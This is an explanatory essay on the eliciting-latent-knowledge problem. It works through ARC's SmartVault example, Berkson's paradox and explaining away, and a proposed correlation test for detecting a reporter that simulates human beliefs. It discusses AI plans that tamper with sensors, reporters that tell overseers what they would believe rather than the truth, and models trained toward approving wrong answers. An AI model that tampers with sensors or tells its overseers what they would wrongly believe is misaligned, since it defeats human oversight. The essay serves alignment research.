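# Explaining away and Berkson-type correlations as signs that a model is predicting human beliefs

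## Why is it hard to tell an honest model from one that predicts human beliefs?

An AI system can answer a question about the world by reporting what it has inferred or by predicting what a person would conclude from the same evidence. The two answers usually agree, because people are mostly right about things they can see clearly. They differ when the evidence misleads people but not the system. Telling the two kinds of system apart is a large part of what AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it has inferred about facts its users cannot observe.

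*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), set out the problem and found weaknesses in each of the many solutions it considered. One idea relied on a statistical pattern called explaining away. When an observation has two possible causes, learning that one of them occurred leaves less reason to suspect the other. This is closely related to Berkson's paradox, in which unrelated things appear correlated because of how the cases were selected. A model that imitates human reasoning could show this pattern in its answers in situations where an honest model would not. This is an indirect test for honesty, worth considering because the obvious tests fail.

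### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and moving parts that guards a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system operates it instead. The core of that system is a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose forecast footage people would rate best.

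Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might trap the robber. Another might let the robber leave with the diamond and put a convincing fake on the pedestal, or make the camera display a picture of a diamond. All of them produce the same footage of a diamond on the pedestal, and nothing in the search favours the plan that traps the robber. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them because extra sensors may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and the owner would always be competing with their own security system.

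The predictor is a better source of information. It can correctly forecast that a hacked camera will show a diamond only if its internal computation somehow reflects the hacking. Whether the camera was hacked is a latent variable, a fact the owner has to infer because they don't observe it. ARC therefore adds a reporter, a second part of the system that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

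The reporter's training labels have to come from people, who can label reliably when they understand what happened. So the natural plan is to train the reporter on people's answers about episodes in which a weak AI operates the vault, because its plans are easy to follow and its tampering is clumsy enough to see. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer check.

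### Some probability, and a test case

To say exactly how that hope could fail, ARC describes the predictor and the human as reasoning about probabilities. We can introduce the terms with an invented record of 100 nights, in which a robber comes on 10, the alarm rings on 20, and both happen on 8.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. The robber comes on 10% of all nights but on 8 of the 20 nights with an alarm, so the probability of a robber given an alarm, written P(robber | alarm), is 40%. Reversing the order gives a different probability, P(alarm | robber), which is 80%.

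Two events are independent when learning about one does not change the probability of the other. Suppose it rains on 30 of the 100 nights, and the robber comes on 3 of those and on 7 of the 70 dry nights. The robber comes on 10% of nights in both cases, so learning whether it rained does not change the probability that the robber came.

Correlation measures how far two events depart from independence. If the robber and the alarm were independent, they would coincide on 10% × 20% = 2% of nights, but they coincide on 8%, an excess of 0.06. The phi coefficient converts this excess to a number between −1 and +1 by dividing it by the product of the two events' standard deviations, which are 0.3 and 0.4 here. The result is 0.06 / 0.12 = 0.5, a fairly strong positive correlation.

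A Bayes net represents probabilities like these as a graph, where each variable is a node and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Here an arrow runs from "robber" to "alarm", and "rain" has no arrows. The net also includes the probabilities themselves. A robber comes with probability 10%, and the alarm rings with probability 80% if there is a robber and about 13% if there is not. Running the net forwards is easy, because one can sample the robber first and then the alarm. Inference goes backwards, from an observation to its likely causes. An alarm with a robber happens on 8% of nights and an alarm without one on 12%, so hearing the alarm raises the probability of a robber from 10%, the prior, to 8 / (8 + 12), or 40%. In a net with very many nodes, inference can be extremely hard to compute.

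Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor works by inference in a very large Bayes net, and that the human has a Bayes net too, with different nodes. The predictor's nodes include the actions, the first and second parts of the video, and everything in between, from whether the diamond is in the room down to the voltage on a wire. Christiano and colleagues use these Bayes nets as a test case and do not claim that minds or neural networks work this way. They expect real predictors to be much messier. ARC wants a training method that succeeds however the predictor reasons, so a method that fails in this simple and conceivable case does not meet that goal. Such a method might still work on every system anyone builds, but ARC thinks real systems will probably do something like this inference among other things, and that the mess is unlikely to make honesty easier to train.

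### Two reporters

ARC wants the reporter to be the direct translator, which puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and sets the human's node to match.

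The human simulator uses much less of the predictor's state. It takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would infer from them, and gives that as its answer. In ARC's phrasing, the direct translator fills in what the human should believe, while the human simulator fills in what the human would believe.

ARC also wrote both reporters as short programs for the Game of Life, a fully specified world in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. The predictor in this example assigns a probability to each possible history of the individual cells. People see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid, and they explain the changing counts with objects, such as a five-cell thing that travels diagonally. To answer whether such an object is at a certain place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all histories that contain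 the matching pattern of cells there. The human simulator converts each history into block counts, computes which objects a person would infer from those counts alone, and averages the results.

The example also shows why a preference for simple programs might not favor the honest model. The direct translator needs a dictionary from objects to cell patterns, and the size of that dictionary grows in proportion to the number of cells in an object. The human's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, a program that imitates the human can be simpler than the direct translator.

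Christiano had given the contrast a compact form earlier in 2021. A person's model of the world has a set of possible histories *s*, a prior *P* over them, and a rule *O* for what one would observe in each history. The AI has its own versions, *s′*, *P′* and *O′*. For a question *q* and an observation *ω*:

HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *ω*))

IntendedAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P′*(*s′* | *O′*(*s′*) = *ω*)))

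HumanAnswer uses the human's prior to infer the state of the world from the observation, then answers based on that state. IntendedAnswer does the inference in the AI's model and then applies *c*, a map from the AI's description of the world to the human's. If a video shows a cat in a room, the cat may be real, or the room may be empty and the camera hacked. The map *c* keeps these two situations distinct, but HumanAnswer relies on the video alone, so it answers that the cat is real in both. It also doesn't need *c*, which may be the most complicated object in either formula. *ARC's first technical report*, in which the Alignment Research Center announced the 2021 work, named learning this kind of map as the core difficulty.

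### Why the labels do not separate them

Here is how each reporter would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the room?"

| What happens | Label from a person | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it after visibly blocking the camera | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and the camera undetectably shows a diamond | None in training; a person would say yes | No | Yes |

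The first three rows can appear in the training data, and both reporters get a perfect score on them. Only the last row separates them, and nobody can label it reliably because its footage fools the labeller. A proposal in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the write-up of a contest for solutions, starts from two worlds with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both. Anyone who knew which world was which could therefore identify it, but the footage doesn't show which is which.

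Occasional mistakes by the labellers make the problem worse, because the human simulator scores a point by reproducing a mistaken label while the direct translator loses one. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that a model can learn, then every model that performs as well as possible under all changes of circumstance will be an "evaluation simulator" (their general term for the human simulator) and will not be honest.

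With perfect feedback, a bad result is no longer guaranteed, but it is still possible. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" are both perfect policies on that data, and they give different answers only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper's main theorem generalises the example. If the evaluator makes no errors in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method has no preference among models that do equally well on the training data, then the method may produce the evaluation simulator. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it would in real training. It also assumes that the humans and the model describe the world with the same variables,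 which leaves out the translation problem that ARC considers central.

In this work, an answer is honest if it is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability given what it has observed. An honest reporter can therefore be wrong. The reporters differ in whose inference produces the answer, the model's or a human's, so checking answers against the facts would not always tell them apart, even if someone had the facts.

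Experiments on language models have produced small versions of both problems. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) use ARC's two reporters to motivate their method. They trained a model to say whether a user's one-digit sum was correct, but the reward also favored approving wrong sums. After training, the false-positive rate was about 48%, roughly the same as before. When the training prompts also described how suggestible the evaluator was, and the test prompts described a strict evaluator, the rate fell to about 22% on average. Three of the nine training runs failed to improve, so the remedy is unreliable, but the other six suggest the model could judge the sums better than its usual answers implied.

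*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an example of labels that are correct but ambiguous. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and is supposed to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu fitted probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations, to recover the true bit. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted on those trials could be tracking either one. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes had perfect accuracy on ally trials. On the same set of rival trials, where the true bit and the prescribed answer differ, one probe ranked the true bit almost perfectly, scoring 0.986 (chance is 0.5), and the other ranked it almost exactly backwards, scoring 0.080.

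Including rival trials labelled with the true bit solved the problem in Jayabahu's main experiments. The owner of the SmartVault can't do the same, because that would require correct labels for the cases that people misjudge. The game was also easier because the prompt stated the bit, so the model did not have to infer it.

We therefore need a reason other than the labels to prefer one reporter. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising reporters for being complex or slow, and comparing a reporter's answers across many inputs. The second approach is a consistency check, which examines how the answers fit together without anyone knowing which are true. For example, tampering might occur in two episodes with nearly identical actions and footage, but a small glitch reveals it in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that episode looks like a human simulator. Correlations between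 answers are a subtler clue. ARC works through a case in which the human simulator's answers about tampering and about the diamond's safety are correlated, while the direct translator's are independent.

If no single answer can separate an honest reporter from a human simulator, the pattern across many answers might. A check for such patterns has to look beyond the labelled episodes, where the two reporters give the same answers and therefore the same patterns. This is possible because the check needs no labels and can run on any future the predictor can forecast.

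## Why do unrelated causes become correlated once their common effect is known?

Two facts can be independent in general but correlated among the cases someone observes. *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) showed how this happens in studies of hospital patients, and the effect is now called Berkson's paradox. ARC's suggestion relies on the same arithmetic.

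### Berkson's patients

Joseph Berkson headed the division of medical statistics at the Mayo Clinic. Some doctors believed that gall bladder disease caused or aggravated diabetes. Downey's *Jumping to Conclusions* quotes Berkson's remark that "in certain medical circles" surgeons were removing the gall bladder as a treatment for diabetes. Berkson argued that hospital records could show a link between the two diseases even if none existed.

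The problem is whom the researcher counts. A laboratory experimenter divides unaffected animals into groups before treating one group, whereas a hospital researcher compares people who already have diseases, and those diseases are part of the reason they are in the hospital.

Berkson imagined a population in which 1% of people have diabetes, 3% have cholecystitis (an inflamed gall bladder), and neither disease affects the chance of having the other. In Downey's simplified version, with a million people, someone with one of the diseases has a 5% chance of being in the hospital, and someone with neither has a 1% chance. Someone with both has two separate 5% chances, which combine to 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%.

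| Condition | People | Chance of being in the hospital | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 300 | 9.75% | 29 |
| Diabetes only | 9,700 | 5% | 485 |
| Cholecystitis only | 29,700 | 5% | 1,485 |
| Neither | 960,300 | 1% | 9,603 |

In the population, 3% of diabetics have cholecystitis, and so do 3% of everyone else. Among the hospital patients, 5.7% of diabetics have it (29 of 514), compared with 13.4% of the others (1,485 of 11,088). Both rates are above 3% because cholecystitis brings people to the hospital. The rate is higher among patients without diabetes because they must be there for some other reason, and cholecystitis is a fairly likely one, whereas diabetic patients already have a reason to be there.

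Epidemiologists usually measure this association with an odds ratio. They multiply the number of people with both conditions by the number with neither, then divide by the product of the other two counts. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means people with one condition are less likely to have the other. The odds ratio is 1 in Downey's population and 0.39 among the patients. The phi coefficient among the patients is only about −0.05, because so few of them have diabetes and so many have neither disease.

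The bias can also create a positive correlation, depending on the comparison group. *The Use of Hospital Data in Studying the Association Between a Characteristic* (Kraus, 1954) recounts that Berkson compared diabetics with patients who had refractive errors, the eye problems that glasses correct. Suppose that diabetes alone brings 5% of those who have it to the hospital, cholecystitis (gall bladder inflammation) 10% and refractive errors 20% (these rates are invented). About 8% of the diabetic patients and 4% of the eye patients will then have cholecystitis. Most of the eye patients came because of their eyes, so there is less reason to suspect that they have gall bladder disease. A surgeon who saw only these two groups could easily conclude that gall bladder disease contributes to diabetes.

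Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* describes this reversal in two hospital studies of malaria and salmonella infection in children. Malaria appeared to protect against salmonella when the comparison group was children without an infection (odds ratio 0.4), but appeared to be a risk factor when the comparison group was children with other bacterial infections (odds ratio 1.9).

### Colliders and explaining away

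In a causal graph of the hospital example, diabetes and cholecystitis each have an arrow pointing to admission. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) defines a collider as a variable that two other variables influence, so admission is a collider. A collider creates no correlation between its causes unless someone conditions on it, that is, looks only at cases where it has a particular value. Researchers who study only admitted patients condition on admission, often without meaning to.

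A shared cause works in the opposite way to a shared effect. If flu causes both fever and a cough, the two symptoms are correlated in the population, but in a simple model they are independent among people known to have flu. Causes of the same symptom, by contrast, become dependent once the symptom is known. Kim and Pearl described this contrast in 1983 in *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*, while working out how a computer program could update its beliefs about causes and symptoms.

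In Kim and Pearl's example, a neighbor phones Mr. Holmes to report that a burglar alarm is sounding near his home. Holmes remembers that an earthquake set the alarm off last time, and while driving home he hears on the radio that there has been another one. He now has less reason to suspect a burglar. In their words, the news "explains away" the alarm. If he had heard the same news before the phone call, it would not have changed how likely he thought a burglary was.

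Suppose that out of 10,000 days, 100 have a burglary, 200 have an earthquake, and 2 have both, as expected if the two are independent. If the alarm rings whenever either one happens and never otherwise, it rings on 298 days.

P(burglary | alarm) = 100 / 298 ≈ 34%

P(burglary | alarm, earthquake) = 2 / 200 = 1%

Hearing the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 1% to 34%, and learning of the earthquake lowers it back to 1%. The earthquake is enough to explain the alarm, so the alarm is no longer evidence of a burglary. If earthquakes set off the alarm only some of the time, the probability would fall less.

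On the days the alarm sounds, the phi coefficient between burglary and earthquake is about −0.98, far stronger than the −0.05 between the two diseases among Downey's patients. This is because only a burglary or an earthquake can set off Holmes's alarm, so ruling out one proves the other. Most of Downey's patients have neither disease, so ruling out diabetes still leaves many other reasons a patient might be in the hospital.

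Druzdzel and Henrion (1993), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, credit the idea of explaining away to Henrion's work in 1986 and to Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning, though Kim and Pearl were already using the phrase in 1983. It describes a change in belief about a single case, whereas Berkson was concerned with a collection of cases. But the calculation is the same for both. For independent causes *A* and *B* and an effect *E*:

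P(*A*, *B* | *E*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*) × P(*E* | *A*, *B*) / P(*E*)

For a researcher, P(*E* | *A*, *B*) is the chance that a person with those conditions ends up in the sample, and for Holmes it is the chance that the alarm rings given those events. Both multiply the prior probability of each combination of *A* and *B* by this factor, then divide by the sum of these products.

A doctor who meets one of Downey's patients can therefore use the researcher's table. If the doctor knows only that the patient is in the hospital, the doctor should put the probability of cholecystitis at 1,514 in 11,602, or 13%. If the doctor then learns that the patient has diabetes, the estimate should fall to 29 in 514, or 5.6%. Experiments are needed to determine whether people actually revise their beliefs this way.

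The doctor has made no mistake, because the question was about this patient. The researcher is also right about the patients, and goes wrong only by treating the correlation as a fact about people in general. The researcher's correlation describes how often conditions occur together across many people, while the doctor's describes how two uncertain beliefs about one person depend on each other. Both kinds can arise with an AI reporter, since anyone who tests it only on episodes with reassuring footage has selected cases much as a hospital does.

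Pearl later used a selection example too, in his book *Causality*, which is quoted in Healthcare Economist's *What is Berkson's paradox?*. If a graduate school admits people who have either high grades or special musical talent, the two will be negatively correlated among its students, even if they are unrelated in the general population, because a student with low grades was probably admitted for musical talent.

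### When causes compete and when they support each other

In Holmes's case and in Downey's table, learning of one cause makes the other less likely. In other cases, it makes the other more likely. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, identified the property that determines the direction and called it product synergy.

We can find it by writing out the odds ratio between *A* and *B* in the cases where *E* occurred. If the causes are independent, their prior probabilities cancel, which leaves only the chances of the effect:

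odds ratio given *E* = [P(*E* | both) × P(*E* | neither)] / [P(*E* | only *A*) × P(*E* | only *B*)]

Once the effect is known, each cause makes the other less likely if this ratio is below 1 (negative product synergy) and more likely if it is above 1 (positive product synergy). If the ratio is exactly 1, the causes remain independent. For Downey's patients, the ratio is (9.75% × 1%) / (5% × 5%), or 0.39, which matches the figure from the patient counts.

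Griffith and colleagues state the rule in epidemiologists' terms. In Downey's example, having one disease multiplies the chance of admission by 5. If the two effects multiplied together, someone with both diseases would be 25 times as likely to be admitted as someone with neither. The induced correlation is negative if the true figure is below 25, positive if it is above 25, and absent if it is exactly 25. The next table changes only the admission rate for people with both diseases.

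| Admission rate with both diseases | Odds ratio among patients | Cholecystitis among diabetic patients | Cholecystitis among other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.75% | 0.39 | 5.7% | 13.4% |
| 25% | 1 | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 2 | 23.6% | 13.4% |

The correlation is typically negative when each cause can produce the effect alone. Druzdzel and Henrion give the example of a farmer with an unusually good crop. Either an efficient fertilizer or good weather might have caused it, so learning that the weather was excellent gives us less reason to credit the fertilizer. Such causes are usually modeled with a noisy-OR, in which each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect. Druzdzel and Henrion prove that in a noisy-OR, once we observe the effect, learning that one cause is present never makes another more likely.

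When an effect depends on having two causes together, and the effect is known to have occurred, learning that one cause was present makes the other more likely. Novick and Cheng (2004) give the example of success, which hard work typically does not produce without talent and opportunity. Leaving opportunity aside, suppose that success comes to half of the people who are talented and work hard, 5% of those who have only one of the two traits, and 1% of those who have neither. Suppose also that a fifth of talented people and a fifth of everyone else work hard. Then about 71% of successful people with talent are hard workers, compared with 56% of successful people without it, which is an odds ratio of 2.

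The positive correlation exists only if some successes came about another way. If everyone who succeeded had both, learning that someone had one would tell us nothing new about the other.

A cause that nobody has observed can also change the sign. Druzdzel and Henrion construct an example with three causes, *a*, *b* and *x*:

| Cause *x* | Effect with *a* and *b* | With only one of them | With neither | Odds ratio of *a* and *b* |
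|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 99% | 80% | 60% | 0.93 |
| Absent | 99% | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Present half the time, unobserved | 99% | 50% | 30% | 1.19 |

Someone who knows whether *x* is present will treat *a* and *b* as competing explanations, but someone who doesn't know may treat each as evidence for the other. If *x* is unknown, learning that *a* is absent makes *x* a likelier explanation of the effect, so *b* is less needed to explain it. *a* and *b* therefore tend to be absent together. Druzdzel and Henrion show that this reversal can't happen in a noisy-OR, which makes the noisy-OR a safer basis for predicting the sign of the correlation.

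The direction of the evidence also matters. Holmes never heard the alarm himself, and his neighbor's call only made it more likely that it had rung. Such indirect evidence for the effect still makes noisy-OR causes negatively correlated. But suppose he had received weak evidence that the alarm was silent, such as a report twice as likely if the alarm was silent as if it rang. That report is equally likely after a burglary, an earthquake or both, and twice as likely if neither happened. The odds ratio is (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.5), or 2, so learning of a burglary would make an earthquake more likely. Certainty that the alarm was silent would remove the correlation.

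### How large the bias is in practice

For about thirty years, Berkson's argument rested on hypothetical numbers. *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias* (Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues, 1978) tested it with household surveys of illness and health care use. The surveys included people whether or not they had been in a hospital, so the researchers could calculate the same odds ratio for the general population and for the recent hospital patients within it. Sackett, one of the researchers, reported two of the results in *Bias in Analytic Research* (1979). The sample had 2,784 people, 257 of whom had been in a hospital in the previous six months.

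| | Respiratory disease and disease of the bones or organs of movement | Allergic or metabolic disease and fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio in the population | 1.06 | 1.89 |
| Odds ratio among hospital patients | 4.06 | 0.37 |
| In hospital, of those with both | 5 of 17 (29%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| In hospital, first condition only | 15 of 207 (7%) | 21 of 136 (15%) |
| In hospital, second condition only | 18 of 184 (10%) | 27 of 127 (21%) |
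| In hospital, neither | 219 of 2,376 (9%) | 208 of 2,508 (8%) |

The product rule explains both changes. Neither respiratory disease nor bone disease alone raised the hospitalization rate much, but 29% of people with both had been hospitalized, so the two diseases were associated among patients despite having almost no association in the population. Allergic or metabolic disease and fatigue each went with more frequent hospital stays when they occurred alone, but not when they occurred together, so their positive association in the population became negative among patients.

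These are large distortions, but they rest on very few people. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 4.06 runs from 1.3 to 12. The 0.37 depends on a single patient who had both conditions; with three such patients, the odds ratio would have been about 1.1. Sackett also presented the two results as examples, so we can't infer from them how large the bias usually is. They give some support to Berkson's claim that the bias occurs in real hospitals, and they suggest that its direction is hard to guess in advance.

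Autopsy records have a similar problem, since everyone in them has died of something. *The Berkson bias in action* (Conn, Snyder and Atterbury, 1979) cites work by Mainland showing that two lethal diseases occur together at autopsy less often than expected from their separate frequencies. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* describes a medical paper that reported a negative correlation between arteriosclerosis and cancer in autopsy data. A simple numerical example showed that different death rates could produce this pattern even if the diseases were unrelated among the living.

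A modern case with much more data comes from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when most countries tested only certain groups, such as health workers and patients with severe symptoms. Health workers could get a test with mild symptoms or none, while other people mostly needed to be very ill to get one. According to *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, health work appeared to protect against severe disease in early studies that used data from these tests.

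Griffith and colleagues measured how selective COVID-19 testing was in UK Biobank, a long-running health study. Only 1,410 of its 486,967 participants at the time had test data. Of the 2,556 characteristics the researchers checked, 811 (32%) were associated with having been tested, including medications, air pollution, frailty and ancestry. Any of these 811 could therefore show a false or distorted association with infection among the people who took a test. The count doesn't measure how much bias resulted, because nobody knew which of the untested participants had been infected.

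The same paper illustrates how large selection bias can be with reports that smokers were less likely to catch COVID-19. The researchers assumed that smoking had no effect on infection, and that smokers made up 27% of the population but only 5% of the sample. They then varied how strongly infection affected the chance of entering the sample, and allowed modest interactions between infection and smoking. In 40% of the combinations, selection alone produced an odds ratio above 2 or below 0.5. This is a share of the settings they chose to try, so it isn't the chance that a real study is this far off. But it shows that a twofold error doesn't require extreme assumptions.

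The paper also includes an example of an unstable estimate. Among users of a symptom-tracking app, those who took ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, were twice as likely as others to report symptoms that suggested COVID-19, after adjusting for age, weight, sex, diabetes and heart disease. An earlier, smaller version of the data had given an odds ratio above 4. Among users who had taken a test, the drugs instead appeared mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the three groups differed in how people came to be in them.

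In other settings the bias is close to zero. Kraus argued that Berkson's warning had made researchers too suspicious of hospital data, including the data that linked smoking to lung cancer. People go to the hospital because of a disease, not because they smoke. Kraus imagined a population in which 60% of people smoke and smoking is unrelated to lung cancer. Half of the cancer patients and 0.5% of everyone else are in the hospital, whether or not they smoke. The hospital then contains 500 cancer patients and 4,995 other people, and 60% of each group smoke. The odds ratio stays at 1 despite the hundredfold difference in admission rates, because admission depends on only one of the two variables.

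Kraus also noted that a real association can disappear if smoking causes the diseases in the comparison group. Catalog of Bias describes a bladder cancer study in which this may have happened. The study found very little association with smoking, but both the cancer patients and the hospital patients they were compared with smoked much more than the general population. The argument also depends on smoking being unrelated to admission for any other reason. Griffith and colleagues point out that a trait can be linked to selection without causing it. For example, smoking would be linked to selection if health workers were more likely to be in the sample and smoked at a different rate from other people.

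The bias is also small when selection is weak, as Downey shows with the SAT scores of about 1,400 young Americans. Math and verbal scores were already strongly correlated in the whole group, at 0.73. The correlation was still 0.69 among students with a combined score of at least 700, which most of the group had. It was close to zero above a cutoff of 1200 and −0.33 among the 95 students who scored at least 1320. Among students with totals of at least 1200 but below 1300, it was −0.84, because when the total is nearly fixed, a higher score on one section has to come with a lower score on the other.

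## Why would a human simulator's answers be correlated when honest answers are not?

Anyone who reasons well about the hospital patients or the burglar alarm will treat the causes as correlated, so we can't tell from the correlation alone whether a reporter is honest. ARC's idea relies on counting every forecast, including those in which the diamond visibly disappears. Honest answers about independent causes are then uncorrelated, but a human simulator's answers are still correlated if the human's model gives the wrong probability for the footage.

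### Christiano's remark about independence

The idea first appeared in one sentence of a comment Christiano wrote in 2021, some months before ARC's report. The comment compared HumanAnswer, which imitates a person's inference, with IntendedAnswer, which translates the AI's own. HumanAnswer spreads its probability more widely, over every history a person would think compatible with the observation.

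Christiano asked whether spreading probability this way would lower the model's score. Suppose the AI gives a probability distribution over histories, and a person scores it after watching the video. The person can't tell which of the histories compatible with the video took place, so they have no reason to prefer a distribution that concentrates on the right one. Under a convexity assumption about the scoring rule, being vague therefore doesn't lower HumanAnswer's score.

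IntendedAnswer could do better if the score also depended on the shape of the distribution. Christiano mentioned a penalty for uncertainty, then suggested that requiring conditional independence might rule out HumanAnswer. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one gives no information about the other. The missing arrows in a Bayes net represent many such independences. For example, someone may believe that, given the vault's actions, hacking the camera has no bearing on whether the vault stops a robber. A reporter whose answers about the two were correlated, given those actions, would contradict that belief.

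HumanAnswer does its inference in the person's own model, so it isn't obvious why it would break such a rule. Christiano and colleagues gave the reason later that year in an appendix on "strange correlations". The human simulator takes the footage from the predictor's Bayes net, then infers its causes in the human's net. If the two nets assign the footage different probabilities, the result can include what the appendix calls "weird acausal correlations", links between events that neither net connects.

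### A harmless-looking property

In the appendix's example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault prevents it. Over some range of inputs, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing appears to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time. Christiano and colleagues concede that 1% is unrealistically high for tampering by random actions, but the argument doesn't depend on that number.

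Some of the action sequences have a property *X* that looks innocent but plays an important part in tampering. For instance, the vault's computer might read the same memory location over and over, which can corrupt nearby locations and eventually the camera's output. (Rowhammer, a real attack on computer memory, uses the same trick.) A person who studies the actions can notice *X*, perhaps with a lot of work, but doesn't know what it does. The predictor's model includes the mechanism. When *X* is present, the two models give these probabilities:

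| Given *X* | Predictor (P_AI) | Human (P_H) |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 1% |
| Successful defence | 1% | 1% |
| Diamond looks safe | 49.51% | 1.99% |

The last row follows from the first two because the diamond looks safe if either event happens. The appendix rounds the figures to 50% and 2%. The exact values are slightly lower because adding the probabilities of tampering and a successful defence double-counts the cases where both happen.

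The person's mistake about *X* would be easy to miss. If tampering happens on 1% of all inputs but on 49% of those with *X*, *X* is present on at most about 2% of inputs. Someone who ignored *X* would still be right about how often the diamond looks safe overall, and would be wrong only about the few inputs with *X*.

### The two sets of answers

Suppose the predictor generates 10,000 possible futures for inputs with *X*. Each is a complete scenario in which tampering either occurs or doesn't. For each one, we ask both reporters whether there was tampering and whether the diamond is safe.

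The direct translator answers from the scenario. It reports tampering in 4,900 futures, a safe diamond in 100, and both in 49. Since 49 is 1% of 4,900, a safe diamond is as common with tampering as without it, so the answers are independent.

In 5,049 of the futures the diamond is visibly gone, so the human simulator answers no to both questions, as the direct translator does. In the other 4,951 the diamond looks safe, and the simulator works out what a person would infer. The person considered the two causes equally likely beforehand, so each now has a probability of just over one half:

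P_H(tampering | *X*, looks safe) = 1% / 1.99% ≈ 50.3%

P_H(both | *X*, looks safe) = 0.01% / 1.99% ≈ 0.5%

For comparison, the predictor's own probability of tampering, given *X* and the same reassuring footage, is 99%.

If the human simulator chooses its answers at random in proportion to the human's probabilities, we should expect these totals:

| Answers in 10,000 futures with *X* | Direct translator | Human simulator |
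|---|---|---|
| Tampering only | 4,851 | 2,463 |
| Diamond safe only | 51 | 2,463 |
| Both | 49 | 25 |
| Neither | 5,049 | 5,049 |
| All tampering | 4,900 (49%) | 2,488 (24.9%) |
| All diamond safe | 100 (1%) | 2,488 (24.9%) |
| "Both" if the answers were independent | 49 | 619 |
| Phi coefficient | 0 | −0.32 |

The human simulator reports both events in 25 futures, whereas independent answers at the same rates would produce about 619. The shortfall corresponds to a covariance of −0.059 and a phi coefficient of −0.32, a moderate negative correlation. A reader of the answers would conclude that tampering and successful defences almost never happen together, although neither model contains any reason they shouldn't.

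The random choice matters because a simulator that always gave the likelier answer to each question would say yes to both whenever the diamond looked safe, since each cause has a probability slightly above one half. Its answers would have a correlation of +1. A reporter doesn't need its own source of randomness, because it can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed for sampling from the human's probabilities, as the Alignment Research Center describes. A reporter that stated probabilities would also reproduce the table if we asked it about each combination of the two events and averaged the results.

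### A discrepancy in the published figures

For the human simulator, Christiano and colleagues give a 25% chance of tampering, a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, and a 0.5% chance of both. The first two figures match the table, but the third is twice as large as it should be.

A footnote shows that the 25% is the human's probability of tampering given safe-looking footage, about 50%, multiplied by the predictor's probability of that footage, also about 50%. Multiplying the 0.5% chance of both by the predictor's probability would likewise give 0.25%. The footnotes don't do this, and the most likely explanation is an oversight. The printed 0.5% is correct among futures where the diamond looks safe, but the two 25% figures refer to all futures with *X*.

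The slip is hard to spot because the direct translator's chance of both also rounds to 0.5%. It barely affects the argument. With 0.5%, the phi coefficient would be about −0.31 instead of −0.32, and either probability of both is far below the 6% that independence would require.

### The general formula

The same calculation works for other numbers. Let *a* be the human's probability of tampering given *X*, and *b* the human's probability of a successful defence. The human treats the two as independent, so the human's probability that the diamond looks safe is

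*q* = *a* + *b* − *ab*

Let *p* be the predictor's probability that the diamond looks safe. Averaged over all futures with *X*, the human simulator's answers have these rates:

tampering: *pa*/*q*

diamond safe: *pb*/*q*

both: *pab*/*q*

The covariance is the rate of "both" minus the product of the other two rates:

covariance = *pab*/*q* − *p*²*ab*/*q*² = *ab* · *p*(*q* − *p*)/*q*²

Everything here except *q* − *p* is positive as long as the human thinks both causes are possible and the diamond sometimes looks safe. The covariance is therefore negative exactly when *p* is greater than *q*, that is, when reassuring footage is more common than the human expects. It is zero when the two models give reassuring footage the same probability. Christiano and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, saying that the direction depends on whether the human underestimates or overestimates the chance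 that the diamond appears safe.

The formula assumes that the diamond looks safe exactly when at least one of the two causes is present. This is an extreme case of negative product synergy. Under this condition, once we see that the diamond looks safe, learning that one cause is present makes the other less likely.

### Why agreement removes the correlation

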